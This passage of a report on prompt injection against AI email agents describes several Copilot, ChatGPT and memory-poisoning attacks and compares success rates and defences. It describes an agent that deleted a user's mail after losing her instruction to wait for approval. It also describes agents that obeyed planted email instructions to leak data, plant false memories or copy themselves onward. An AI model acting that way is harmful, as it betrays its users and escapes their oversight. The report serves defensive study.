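Faisal reports that Cato believes "too little progress has been made" in the 18 months since EchoLeak. Cato's main explanation is that Copilot still could not reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions. Microsoft's defences against prompt injection stopped none of the three attacks. Gruss had identified the same fault in 2025, when he told Goldman that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He expected a lasting fix to require either models that separate the two better or compulsory controls in the software around them.

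Faisal adds that each of Copilot's new abilities gave data another way out. This explains the attacks that used documents and programs, but not the one that used an image, since EchoLeak had already sent data out through an image in 2025. The route through Bing was not new either. Antipov points out that SearchLeak had used a similar channel, though it needed at least one click, and Varonis had made that public about six weeks before Cato's first report to Microsoft. The image attack best supports Cato's criticism because it combined an entry point and a type of channel that Microsoft already knew about.

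The higher number of flaws found in 2026 does not prove that Copilot had become less secure. Cato used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt, which allowed a more thorough search than a team could do by hand. Cato has not said how many attempts failed. Microsoft fixed all three flaws faster than it had fixed EchoLeak, though it had seen this kind of attack before.

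Cato sells security for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the criticism, and Ravia's account of EchoLeak ends by recommending Aim's own protective product. But Microsoft fixed all three flaws, so the criticism does not depend only on Cato's claims.

In its brief advisory on ReLeak, Microsoft says that customers need to take no action because the fixes are on its own servers. It does not address the complaint about progress. After EchoLeak, Microsoft had told Goldman that it was adding further layers of defence, but ReLeak shows that whatever it added was not enough.

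OpenAI had a similar experience. In January 2026 Radware disclosed ZombieAgent, another attack on ChatGPT that got past the fix for ShadowLeak, and OpenAI had to issue a second fix. Both companies' fixes fit Willison's observation that vendors mostly close the reported channel.

Customers could do little about this. Ravia knew of no setting or change in user behaviour that would have prevented EchoLeak, other than not using Copilot. Vendors and researchers also normally keep such a flaw secret until it is fixed, to avoid helping criminals. For more than three months in 2026, Microsoft and Cato knew that an unread email could make Copilot leak company data, while the companies using it were unaware of the risk.

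## How an agent has been made to mislead its user or act in the user's name

Closing the outbound channel does not stop attacks that deceive the user or act in the user's name. The simplest of these attacks require only that the agent can read mail.

### False summaries

In Figueroa's 2025 demonstration, a false warning in Gemini's summary urged the user to phone a number the attacker had chosen. The email contained no link or attachment for a filter to catch. Figueroa rated the risk as moderate, partly because the fraud depended on the user making the call. Researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and the method still worked after Google published countermeasures.

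Google had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against real users, according to Tom's Guide. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reported that Google had also updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links. Blocking links would not have caught a warning that gave only a phone number.

Permiso's tests of Copilot produced similar false alerts. In the simplest test, Outlook's summary button detected the suspicious text and refused to summarise the email. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* reports that results became less predictable with a longer, more natural email. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to produce a normal summary with the attacker's text at the end. In one version, that text looked like a Microsoft security alert and included a link.

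Permiso also saw Copilot look up the user's recent Teams messages and put information from them into the attacker's link. Clicking the link in the false alert could then have sent that information to the attacker. Permiso reported the flaw, CVE-2026-26133, on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 11 March.

Permiso argues that people trust Copilot's summary panel more than they trust an email. This is plausible, but neither Permiso nor Figueroa measured how many users would believe the warning.

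A false summary can also do harm without alerting the user. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes Gibney's August 2026 test for Forcepoint, which used two emails about an invoice that looked almost identical to a reader. One contained 472 characters of hidden text. The summariser processed each email ten times. All ten summaries of the altered email gave a false date and an amount more than five times the real one. None included the real deadline or mentioned that the email contained conflicting information, so a user who relied on the summary would have had no reason to check.

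Gibney set the criteria for success before the test, so they weren't chosen to fit the results. But the perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because Gibney turned off most of the random variation in the model's output, making the ten runs close to one run repeated. The test also used only one message and one model, with no protections, so it can't show how often a commercial product would fail.

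### False facts in long-term memory

A user can discover a false summary by opening the email, but a false entry in an agent's memory is harder to notice because people rarely inspect what their agent has stored. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (July 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a single email could plant such an entry without the user noticing, and whether the entry would later change the agent's behaviour.

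They describe one run of an agent as

(y, Δs) = A(s, t, x; ω)

where s is the agent's stored memory, t the task, x the email from outside and ω the agent's configuration, including its model. The run produces a visible reply y and a change in memory Δs, which turns the old memory s into a new one, s′. In a later session the user asks a new question q:

(b, Δs′) = A(s′, q, ∅; ω)

The symbol ∅ means that the agent reads no email this time, but its behaviour b still depends on s′, which contains the false entry. The agent now reads the text as part of its own records rather than as mail from a stranger. Many agents load certain memory files in every session, so an entry there can influence conversations unrelated to the email.

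The researchers built 108 test cases covering dangers such as financial loss and bad health advice. Each case included an inbox of ordinary messages with one malicious email among them, a false fact or preference for that email to plant, and a question to ask in a later session. The agents fetched the messages from a working mail server with a normal email tool. The researchers trained a small language model to write the malicious emails, using 52 of the cases and a simulated agent. They then tested it on the other 56 cases, allowing it one email per case and no feedback from the target.

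An attack succeeded only if the agent stored the false entry, its visible reply did not reveal this, and the entry later affected its behaviour. For N cases, the success rate is

(1/N) Σ I_injection · I_stealth · I_effect

where each I is 1 if the attack met that condition and 0 if it did not. The table shows the results for the two ways in which an agent may come to read the mail.

| Model running the agent | Agent checks mail on a schedule | User asks about mail |
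|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |

GPT-5.4 ran in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and the two Claude models ran in an agent that the researchers built with Anthropic's development kit. The attack also worked on two other agents, NanoClaw and Hermes, in just over 80% of scheduled checks. Attacks on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded when the attacker had trained a model for the job, but never with simple handwritten instructions.

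Scheduled checks were more dangerous because the agent could finish one without sending the user any message. When the user asked about mail, MiniMax-M2.5 still stored the false entry in 98.2% of cases, but it did better because its reply usually included its reasoning, which revealed the attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that such attacks may be harder to notice when agents tell users less about their work.

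Asking the agent to report what it had checked and done reduced the attack's success rate from 75.0% to 1.8% for GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw and from 48.2% to 23.2% for Sonnet 4.6. But OpenClaw still stored the false entry in 67.9% of cases. The request mostly exposed the attack instead of preventing it, and the user would still have had to read the reply and correct the memory.

The main success rates are probably somewhat too high. The researchers began with 200 candidate cases and kept the 108 in which a false entry, placed directly in memory, had the intended effect on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. This selection made the third condition easier to meet, at least for that agent. They also assumed that the email had passed any spam filter, and did not test whether an entry would survive weeks of normal use. The agents were real software, but they ran in isolated containers with invented users.

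Researchers have also changed the memory of released products. ERNW did this to Shortwave's assistant by email. OpenAI had tried to prevent such changes in ChatGPT by making memory unavailable once a chat had used a connector, but Radware's *ZombieAgent*, disclosed in January 2026, got around the restriction with a malicious file that the user shared with ChatGPT. ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in new chats. In Radware's main demonstration the task was to leak data, but the researchers also altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice.

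### An email that could resume a coding agent

AgenticMail is software that gives AI agents their own email addresses and phone numbers. In 2026 its developers fixed a flaw that let outside email reach Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-57495 Detail*, any outside email to a particular inbox made AgenticMail resume the operator's Claude Code session with permission checks off. AgenticMail then put the sender's details, the subject and a preview of the message into the agent's prompt. The agent could run commands, change files and open web pages under the operator's identity.

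The attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT worked only after the user asked a question. Here the email itself triggered the agent, so the attacker did not need to guess what the user might ask.

AgenticMail's underlying mistake was the conventional one of not checking that the message came from the operator before resuming the session. Another part of the program made that check for a less powerful function. Unlike prompt injection, this kind of omission has a known and complete fix.

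GitLab's *GHSA-fq4x-789w-jg5h* (2026), an advisory dated 18 June, gives the flaw a medium severity score of 5.9 out of 10. The NVD record, published on 20 July, gives it a high score of 8.2. The two scores use different versions of the same scale, so the increase does not mean that anyone had found a greater danger. Both are based only on unauthorised changes, with no loss of confidential information. That seems optimistic, because an agent that can run commands could presumably also read the operator's files.

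The two records establish that a stranger's text could reach an agent with full permissions, but not how often the model would have followed it. Neither mentions a real attack, or a test in which the agent obeyed a malicious email.

### Spread from one user to another

An injected instruction can spread from one email agent to another, much as a computer worm copies itself between machines, if it makes each agent repeat it in outgoing mail. Researchers first demonstrated this in 2024 with an experiment called Morris II, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises. They built a test system from 2,000 messages belonging to 20 Enron employees. An assistant stored an incoming malicious message, retrieved it later while writing an email, and copied the instruction into that email along with private information.

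An updated version of the study reports that, in one set-up, about one in five generated messages compromised another assistant. The researchers also followed the instruction through a chain of 20 assistants. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the assistants copied the instruction and carried out its harmful task almost every time. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate fell to 64%.

Whether such an attack would grow depends on how many recipients have a vulnerable agent. Suppose an affected agent sends n messages, a share v of the recipients have vulnerable agents, and the attack succeeds on a share p of those. The average number of new infections is then

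R = n · v · p

and the attack grows only while R is above 1. With p at one in five, as in Morris II, and one recipient in ten vulnerable, each affected agent would have to send more than 50 infected messages. If half the recipients were vulnerable, more than ten would be enough. This is only a rough illustration, since it ignores repeated contact between the same people and any response by the vendor. But it shows why an attack that dies out among a few users could spread once email agents are common.

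ZombieAgent used a different method that did not require ChatGPT to send mail. The malicious email made ChatGPT collect addresses from the user's inbox and pass them to the attacker's server, which then sent the same email to each address. Because the server did the copying, the instruction was not strictly self-replicating, and shutting down the server would have stopped the spread. Radware reported its findings on 26 September 2025. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* dates OpenAI's fix to 16 December, about three weeks before the public disclosure. Radware demonstrated the method on a released product but reported no spread among real users.

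Documents can also carry instructions from one user to another. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a blog post by Håkon Måløy, describes an attack on Copilot in Word that begins when a user drafts a report from a document containing hidden instructions. Copilot could change figures in the report and copy the instructions into it. If a colleague later used that report as a source, the attack could happen again without the original document. The colleague would have little reason to suspect the report, because it came from inside the organisation.

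Måløy reported the flaw to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. The first fix went live on 3 April and blocked the original wording, but Måløy soon succeeded with a version aimed at financial figures. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. A day later Måløy reproduced the whole attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6.

Måløy published on 28 July without waiting for a complete fix, but withheld the text that made the attack work. Måløy argued that organisations cannot reduce their exposure to a danger they do not know about. In *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure*, Constantin (2026) counts the 144 days from the private report to Microsoft, although the public had known about the attack for two days. Måløy demonstrated the attack in a released product but described no case of it spreading in a real organisation.

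In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models could also spread injected instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents in simulated environments copied the instructions into their own emails and files. In one example from CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a user asked an assistant to answer an email about a training session. The assistant's reply contained the attacker's instruction, so any agent that read the reply would receive it too.

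GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, found these cases in June 2026. OpenAI had deliberately made self-copying one of GPT-Red's goals. The email example involved the small model GPT-5.4-mini, but a test with the workplace chat service Slack succeeded against the larger GPT-5.5. OpenAI has seen no sign of such instructions outside its training environments, and is training future models to resist them.

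### Deletion without an attacker

An agent can also damage a mailbox when nobody has attacked it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her main inbox. She told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting, but it began deleting messages anyway. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

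Accounts differ on how much email Yue lost. TechBriefly (2026) reports a loss of more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" them. In *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026), the researcher Kate Crawford says that Yue lost her entire inbox.

Yue had tested the agent for weeks on a small inbox, and called it a "rookie mistake" to assume the same instruction would work on a large one. Her main inbox contained too much text for the model to process at once, so OpenClaw condensed the earlier part of the session. This process, known as compaction, removed the instruction to wait.

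Part of the user's instruction (I_u in Wu and colleagues' notation) had disappeared from the context, whereas in a prompt injection the attacker adds an instruction through the retrieved mail (M_t). A filter for malicious text would not have helped Yue, because there was no malicious text. Both problems arise when the limit on the agent exists only as text given to the model. If the middleware had held back every deletion until Yue approved it, the agent could not have deleted her mail by mistake or on an attacker's instructions.

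## How often attacks succeed and what defences change

Disclosures such as EchoLeak prove that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work. Three studies have measured success rates for attacks on agents that read email. Their headline results range from under 1% to 100%, largely because the studies counted different things.

### Applications from public code sites

Wu and colleagues first posted their study in July 2025 and have since repeated it with newer models. In the first part, they built email agents on four popular software frameworks and ran each with six models. The attacker had four goals: stealing a private message, sending a phishing email from the user's account, giving the user a false answer, and damaging the mailbox by deleting messages or filling it with drafts. The researchers tested each goal 20 times with each model, for 480 trials in all. They judged success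 by the result, such as whether the private message had arrived in the attacker's inbox.

The attack designed for email succeeded in 353 trials, or 73.5%. It makes a false claim about the state of the mailbox so that the harmful operation looks like part of the agent's job. Four older methods with fixed wording succeeded in 4.6% to 8.1% of trials. The best of three automated methods, which refine a message in advance, succeeded in 33.1%. The attacker's goal made less difference than the method. False answers succeeded most often (79.2%) and phishing from the user's account least often (67.5%).

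For the second part, the researchers searched GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers publish code and models, and found 104 candidate applications. They kept the 63 that worked with a test mailbox, ran each one on Gmail with all six models, and tried to steal a private message. With repeated attempts, the attack eventually succeeded in every case.

| Model | Success in the controlled trials | Average attempts needed to hijack an application |
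|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 1.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.5% | 2.40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3.5 | 78.8% | 1.57 |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.5% | 1.63 |

The 100% result therefore means that an attack eventually succeeded against every application, not that every email worked. Attacking all 378 combinations of application and model took 696 attempts, so about 54% of attempts succeeded. In the controlled trials, attacks with the same goal succeeded 76.7% of the time. The finished applications were somewhat harder to attack than the researchers' own agents, but two or three emails were usually enough.

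The email provider made little difference. In tests of GPT-5.2 with ten email services, the average was 1.89 attempts. The study's total of 870 tests seems to count the Gmail tests with GPT-5.2 twice, which would leave 807 separate combinations.

The researchers sampled only applications whose code they could review, so the results provide little evidence about closed products such as Copilot, whose makers add their own protections. But people do use the sampled applications, and the flaws with CVE numbers were still unfixed when the study was published.

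### A public competition

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to attack a simulated email assistant. Entrants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. At the last of four levels, the message had to contain a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts in two phases.

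The entrants had advantages that most criminals lack. They knew which defences they faced, learned after each attempt which stages it had passed, and paid no penalty for failing. They could not, however, see the assistant's replies. In the first phase, most attempts failed somewhere along the way:

| Stage reached | Emails |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 |
| Retrieved by the assistant | 362,000 |
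| Not flagged by a detector | 180,000 |
| Made the assistant use its tool for sending mail | 7,200 |
| Right address | 6,100 |
| Right address and right content | 3,000 |

Only 0.8% of submissions succeeded. The detectors flagged another 21,400 emails that had completed every other step. Without the detectors, the success rate would have been about 6.6%.

The picture changes if one counts teams instead of emails. These are the shares of teams that eventually beat each defence at the fourth level, with GPT-4o mini running the assistant:

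| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier trained to recognise prompt injection | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting, which marks retrieved mail as data | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker, which looks inside the model for signs that its task has changed | 44.0% |
| A second language model acting as judge | 31.8% |
| All of them together | 16.6% |

Across all levels, successful teams needed an average of 89 attempts to beat the text classifier, 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the judge, although the numbers varied greatly between teams. The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase, and nobody beat the full set protecting GPT-4o mini. They had changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change mattered.

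GPT-4o mini and Phi-3, the other model in the competition, are now old, and their scores are of historical interest. The organisers later replayed entries against models that had not taken part, counting an attack as successful if the model made the unauthorised tool call. Attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning. The rate was 32% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. In another test, GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attack emails based on patterns in the successful entries. These emails succeeded 18% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% of the time against GPT-5.2.

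### A working agent with a test inbox

*LivePI*, a University of Pennsylvania study, tested OpenClaw on a real server in 2026, giving it a Gmail test account, several chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. It tested each model with 50 malicious emails, which combined ten attack techniques with five goals: stealing wallet details, forwarding a summary of private mail, switching off the firewall, running an unknown program and transferring cryptocurrency.

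GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attacker's goal in ten of the 50 cases (20%), Gemini 3.1 Pro in six (12%), Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 in three each (6%), and Claude Opus 4.6 in one (2%). One success in 50 is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 10%, so these results don't reliably rank the last three models.

Attacks succeeded far more often through group chat than through email. All five models obeyed all 15 malicious messages posted in shared WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack groups. The researchers traced the difference to OpenClaw's middleware, which passed messages from group members to the model as if the user had written them, but labelled emails as tool output.

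### Why the rates differ

Attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded in 72.5% of Wu and colleagues' controlled trials, but with only 2% of the new emails that GPT-5.4 wrote for the competition's organisers. An attack success rate therefore depends on the message, agent and goal as well as the model.

| Study | What the agent was | How the attacker worked | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, controlled trials | Agents built for the test | New method designed for email, one attempt per trial | 73.5% of trials |
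| Wu and colleagues, applications | 63 published applications | The same method, repeated until it worked | All applications |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues, first phase | Simulated assistant with known defences | People who adapted after each failure | 0.8% of emails, but up to 60% of teams at the fourth level with GPT-4o mini |
| *LivePI*, email | OpenClaw with a working inbox | Fixed set of 50 emails | 2% to 20% of emails |

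Attack success rates differ most between fixed and adaptive attackers. A fixed test uses a prepared list of messages, often ones that developers have already seen. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that GPT-5 failed at most 0.2% of the time on earlier tests of agents, compared with 22.8% on the competition's entries. A determined attacker may succeed even more often, because nobody wrote those entries with GPT-5 in mind.

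The number of attempts matters almost as much. The success rate per email measures the danger from one message, and the rate per team shows how that danger changes when someone keeps trying. The rate per email also falls when competitors submit hundreds of poor attempts while they learn, even though the assistant is no safer.

Testing a model alone can make a product look more or less vulnerable than it is. A product may have filters and permission checks that the model lacks, which probably helps explain why published applications resisted Wu and colleagues' attacks better than agents built for the test. But a product can also make a model more vulnerable. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instructions in one malicious email in 50 and in every malicious group message. OpenClaw's labelling explains at least part of that gap, though the group messages were also worded differently from the emails,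 which may have contributed.

The attacker's goal probably also affects how often attacks succeed. The competition's main task was sending a harmless confirmation to a stranger, which looks much less suspicious than switching off a firewall or emptying a wallet.

### A low rate over many attempts

Suppose that each malicious email has a 0.5% chance of success, slightly below the competition's overall rate, and that attempts are independent. Each email then has a 99.5% chance of failing, and the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

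1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

An agent that resists 199 attacks out of 200 is not safe from a persistent sender, because email costs almost nothing to send. With 139 emails, the attacker has a better than even chance of at least one attack succeeding, and with 1,000 the chance is over 99%.

In practice attempts are rarely independent, so the true chance may be lower or higher. It is lower if attempts tend to fail together. For example, the average of 0.5% could arise because one agent in 200 obeys every malicious email and the other 199 obey none. Sending 100 emails to one agent would then give the attacker a 0.5% chance of success, the same as sending one.

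Published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show this effect. According to VentureBeat, which draws on the system card that Anthropic released in February 2026, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one in eight attempts would succeed 79% of the time. The measured figure after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, so almost every attempt must have failed in some of the test scenarios.

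The true chance is higher if the attacker learns from each failure, as the competition's entrants did. A criminal emailing a stranger gets less feedback, but could practise on another copy of the same product.

If an attacker sends the same email to 100 people who use the same agent, it may work on most of them or on none. Compared with independent attempts, this makes it less likely that anyone will be a victim but more likely that a successful attack will have many victims.

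### What developers report about newer models

Developers publish test results for a new model in a document called a system card. Several now include prompt injection tests, but these mostly cover work other than reading email. The results for Opus 4.6 show that success rates in one setting are a poor guide to those in another. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards, but on the graphical interface, attackers who had 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time even with safeguards.

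Digital Applied (2026) reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario, so the meaning of the figure depends on whether it is a rate per attempt or per scenario. At 0.41% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model resisted the attacks in almost every scenario.

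Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, a version of the same model, had achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan, but described its general resistance to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of two earlier models. Gray Swan keeps most of the test private, which prevents developers from tuning their models to it but also makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

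Anthropic has since released two newer versions, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. In the September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic divides its own prompt-injection tests into coding, computer use and browser use. An agent that opens Gmail in a browser resembles the browser tests, but one that fetches mail through a connector does not closely resemble any of the three. The card for Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also has a section on prompt injection.

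OpenAI's results also differ by setting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attacker typed instructions straight into the chat, but failed more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, as they would in a malicious email. A caution about alignment tests that OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September also applies to prompt injection. It states that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

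These claims of progress do not contradict David C at the NCSC and Gavish at Google, neither of whom expects a complete fix, because a developer can report its lowest attack success rate so far while that rate is still above zero. Abdelnabi, the first author of the competition study, has since co-written *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* with Eugene Bagdasarian. When any stranger can email the mailbox an agent reads, the remaining failures matter more than the improvement on last year's model.

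### How defences compare against one attack

A defence can act before a message reaches the mailbox, while the model reads it, when the agent tries to do something, or when a person approves the action. Wu and colleagues ran their email attack against defences of several kinds, with the same agents and models each time:

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 73.5% |
| Instructions and markers that separate mail from commands (four methods) | 71.3% to 72.9% |
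| A language model that looks for attacks (three methods) | 69.6% to 71.0% |
| An instruction to distrust unverified claims about the mailbox | 60.6% |
| AlignmentCheck, which compares the agent's behaviour with the user's task | 37.5% |
| Progent, which limits the tools available for each task | 26.7% |
| EmailStateGuard, which checks claims about the mailbox and limits actions | 0% |

The defences that only changed or inspected text achieved little. Controlling the agent's actions was much more effective, even when the defence was not tailored to the attack.

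### Blocking the message before delivery

If a filter removes a malicious email before it reaches the mailbox, the agent cannot read it. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced this kind of protection in Defender for Office 365, its email security service. When Defender detects a prompt injection in an email, it classifies the email as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it. The protection is on by default for eligible customers. Microsoft planned a public preview from early July and general release in early September.

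It covers only organisations with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or a subscription that includes it. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) lists these subscriptions as Office 365 E5 and Microsoft 365 E5 and E7. Office 365 IT Pros concludes that shared mailboxes need Plan 2 as well, because Copilot can read any shared mailbox that the user has permission to open, and these mailboxes often receive mail from outside the organisation.

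Microsoft's announcement does not give a detection rate. The nearest evidence comes from the competition, which used another Microsoft product, the Prompt Shield classifier. Two versions of the classifier caught 60% and 68% of the first-phase emails that had made the assistant use its sending tool. In the second phase, when entrants wrote harder attacks, the two versions caught 43% and 49%. A language model acting as judge caught 99.4% in the first phase and 96.5% in the second, and a combination of detectors caught 99.8% in the first phase.

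The judge did far better than the similar detectors Wu and colleagues tested, which stopped only about one attack in 20, but the two studies used different detector prompts and, more importantly, different attacks. A detector that recognises nearly every attack in one collection can miss nearly every attack in another. Ordinary spam filters may not help either. Four popular open-source classifiers for spam and phishing flagged between 5% and 9% of Wu and colleagues' emails, which is unsurprising because they are designed to recognise messages that deceive people rather than AI agents.

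Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that legitimate email is full of instructions. "Please send the figures to Anna by Friday" is a normal request from a colleague, and a malicious email may look much the same. A stricter filter will therefore quarantine more genuine mail. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a company that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would have ten of them quarantined. Microsoft advises customers to report such mistakes and to make exceptions where necessary. Using a language model to judge every message also costs much more than running a simple classifier.

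Filtering does not remove the need to repair the agent, and Microsoft was still fixing the ReLeak flaws in Copilot in November.

Microsoft also offers a rule that stops Copilot from using external email when it answers a question. The rule covers messages already in the mailbox and does not require Plan 2. It removes untrusted content, one of Willison's three conditions for data theft, at least for outside email. A major drawback is that Copilot can no longer use messages from customers and suppliers to answer questions. A malicious email from a colleague's hijacked account would presumably still reach Copilot, since it comes from inside the organisation.

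### Separating content from instructions

If the filter misses a message, developers can still try to make the model treat it as information rather than a command. They can train the model to give outside content less authority, or mark retrieved mail so that the model recognises where it came from.

Training appears to help. Teams in the competition had less success against GPT-4o mini, whose training ranks instructions by source, than against Phi-3. But the models differ in many other ways, so the training may not be the only reason. Fixed tests can also overstate the benefit of such training. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded less than 5% of the time in earlier tests, but 32% of the time when they were taken from the competition's entries.

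The evidence on marking is mixed. With GPT-4o mini at the fourth level, spotlighting stopped more teams than the text classifier but fewer than TaskTracker or the judge. It made almost no difference against Wu and colleagues' attack, which gives the model false information about the mailbox. A label can correctly identify an email as the source without showing whether the information is true.

Marking can also make an assistant less useful. When Phi-3 had to read more than a couple of emails with spotlighting, almost all attacks failed, but the organisers suspected that the model could no longer process the heavily marked text properly. They therefore consider GPT-4o mini, which still worked normally, the more realistic test.

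Abdelnabi and colleagues propose that future defences check whether an instruction addresses the user or the assistant, whether the action it calls for fits the current task, and whether the user asked for it. AlignmentCheck already does part of this by comparing the agent's behaviour with the task. In Wu and colleagues' test, it roughly halved the attack success rate, but more than a third of attacks still succeeded because a harmful action can appear relevant to the task when the agent has false information.

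### Limiting recipients and tools

Limiting an agent's actions is meant to prevent harm even if the model obeys an attacker. A developer can remove tools that a task does not need, or allow the agent to send mail only to approved recipients. Progent, which sets such limits for each task, performed best among the general-purpose defences in Wu and colleagues' comparison. It still let through 26.7% of attacks, because an attacker can misuse the tools a task does need, such as one that sends email.

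Allowing the agent to email only approved contacts would block some attacks. Two of the goals in *LivePI*, stealing wallet details and forwarding a summary of private mail, required a message to an outside address. But the restriction would not stop the agent from sending approved contacts a phishing link, which GPT-4o almost always did in the retrieval study by Chang and colleagues. The agent also could not answer a new customer until someone approved the address. None of the three studies measured the effect of recipient limits alone.

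Before the agent acts on a claim about the mailbox, EmailStateGuard checks the claim with the email provider. It then checks whether the tool, recipient and extent of the action suit the user's task. For example, even if the mailbox really is full, that does not justify sending its contents to a stranger.

The guard stopped all 480 attacks. However, the same researchers designed both the attack and the guard, and the guard targets exactly the kind of claim the attack depends on. The result supports their explanation of why the attack works, but does not show that the guard would stop a different attack. Even this attack might still occasionally succeed. If its true success rate were 0.5%, as in the example above, 480 attempts would produce no successes about 9% of the time.

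*LivePI* also describes a defence that reduced successful attacks to zero. One layer looks for suspicious instructions in what the model is about to read, and a second allows each tool call, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. The defence also includes seven rules for sensitive resources in the paper's own test, such as the wallet. Without the defence, attacks succeeded in 27.2% of all 169 cases, including those that did not involve email. *LivePI* tests the defence only with GPT-5.3-Codex and does not present it as general protection.

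This defence rarely interrupted normal work. In 123 ordinary tasks, it blocked one of the agent's 899 tool calls and sent eight for review, about one interruption for every 14 tasks. The researchers warn that interruptions could be more common in a workplace with more sensitive resources, because their rules did not cover many of the tools that the ordinary tasks used.

### Human approval

Requiring a person's approval before the agent deletes or sends mail can be very effective, provided that the middleware enforces the requirement. Summer Yue relied instead on an instruction to the agent, which an agent can lose.

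Some agents ask for confirmation when a request seems unusual, but users cannot count on this. In Wu and colleagues' controlled trials, only 12 of the 480 attacks (2.5%) failed because the agent asked for confirmation or further authorisation. The researchers consider compulsory approval of every high-risk action a trade-off because it limits the damage but interrupts the automation people use agents for.

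Selective review, as in *LivePI*, reduces the number of actions a user must approve. The 123 ordinary tasks produced eight approval requests, but would have produced 899 if the user had to approve every tool call. Few people would read the last hundred of those as carefully as the first. Selective review leaves more time to examine each request, but it depends on the rules picking out the right actions.

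The published success rates for approval assume that the person makes the right decision. *LivePI* counts an attack as stopped once the defence has sent it for review, and Wu and colleagues count a request for confirmation as a failed attack. Neither study tested whether a busy user would refuse. A request that shows the actual recipient and the full text of the message gives the user a fair chance of noticing the attack, but one that shows only the agent's description may repeat the attacker's false account. Approval also does not protect against a false summary, because the agent takes no action that the user could refuse.

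## What has been found in real mail

In October 2026 two security firms reported phishing campaigns that carried hidden instructions for the AI agents reading the recipients' mail. Most other attempts to manipulate AI through real email targeted AI mail filters, and many of those messages contained no instructions for the AI. No one who found such messages has named a person or company that lost data or money because an email agent followed a stranger's instructions.

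Attacks on email filters are weak evidence about the risk of giving an agent access to a mailbox, even though both kinds of attack can use hidden text. After a malicious message gets past a filter, a person still has to believe it, whereas an agent that is fooled may itself act on the message.

### Messages aimed at AI mail filters

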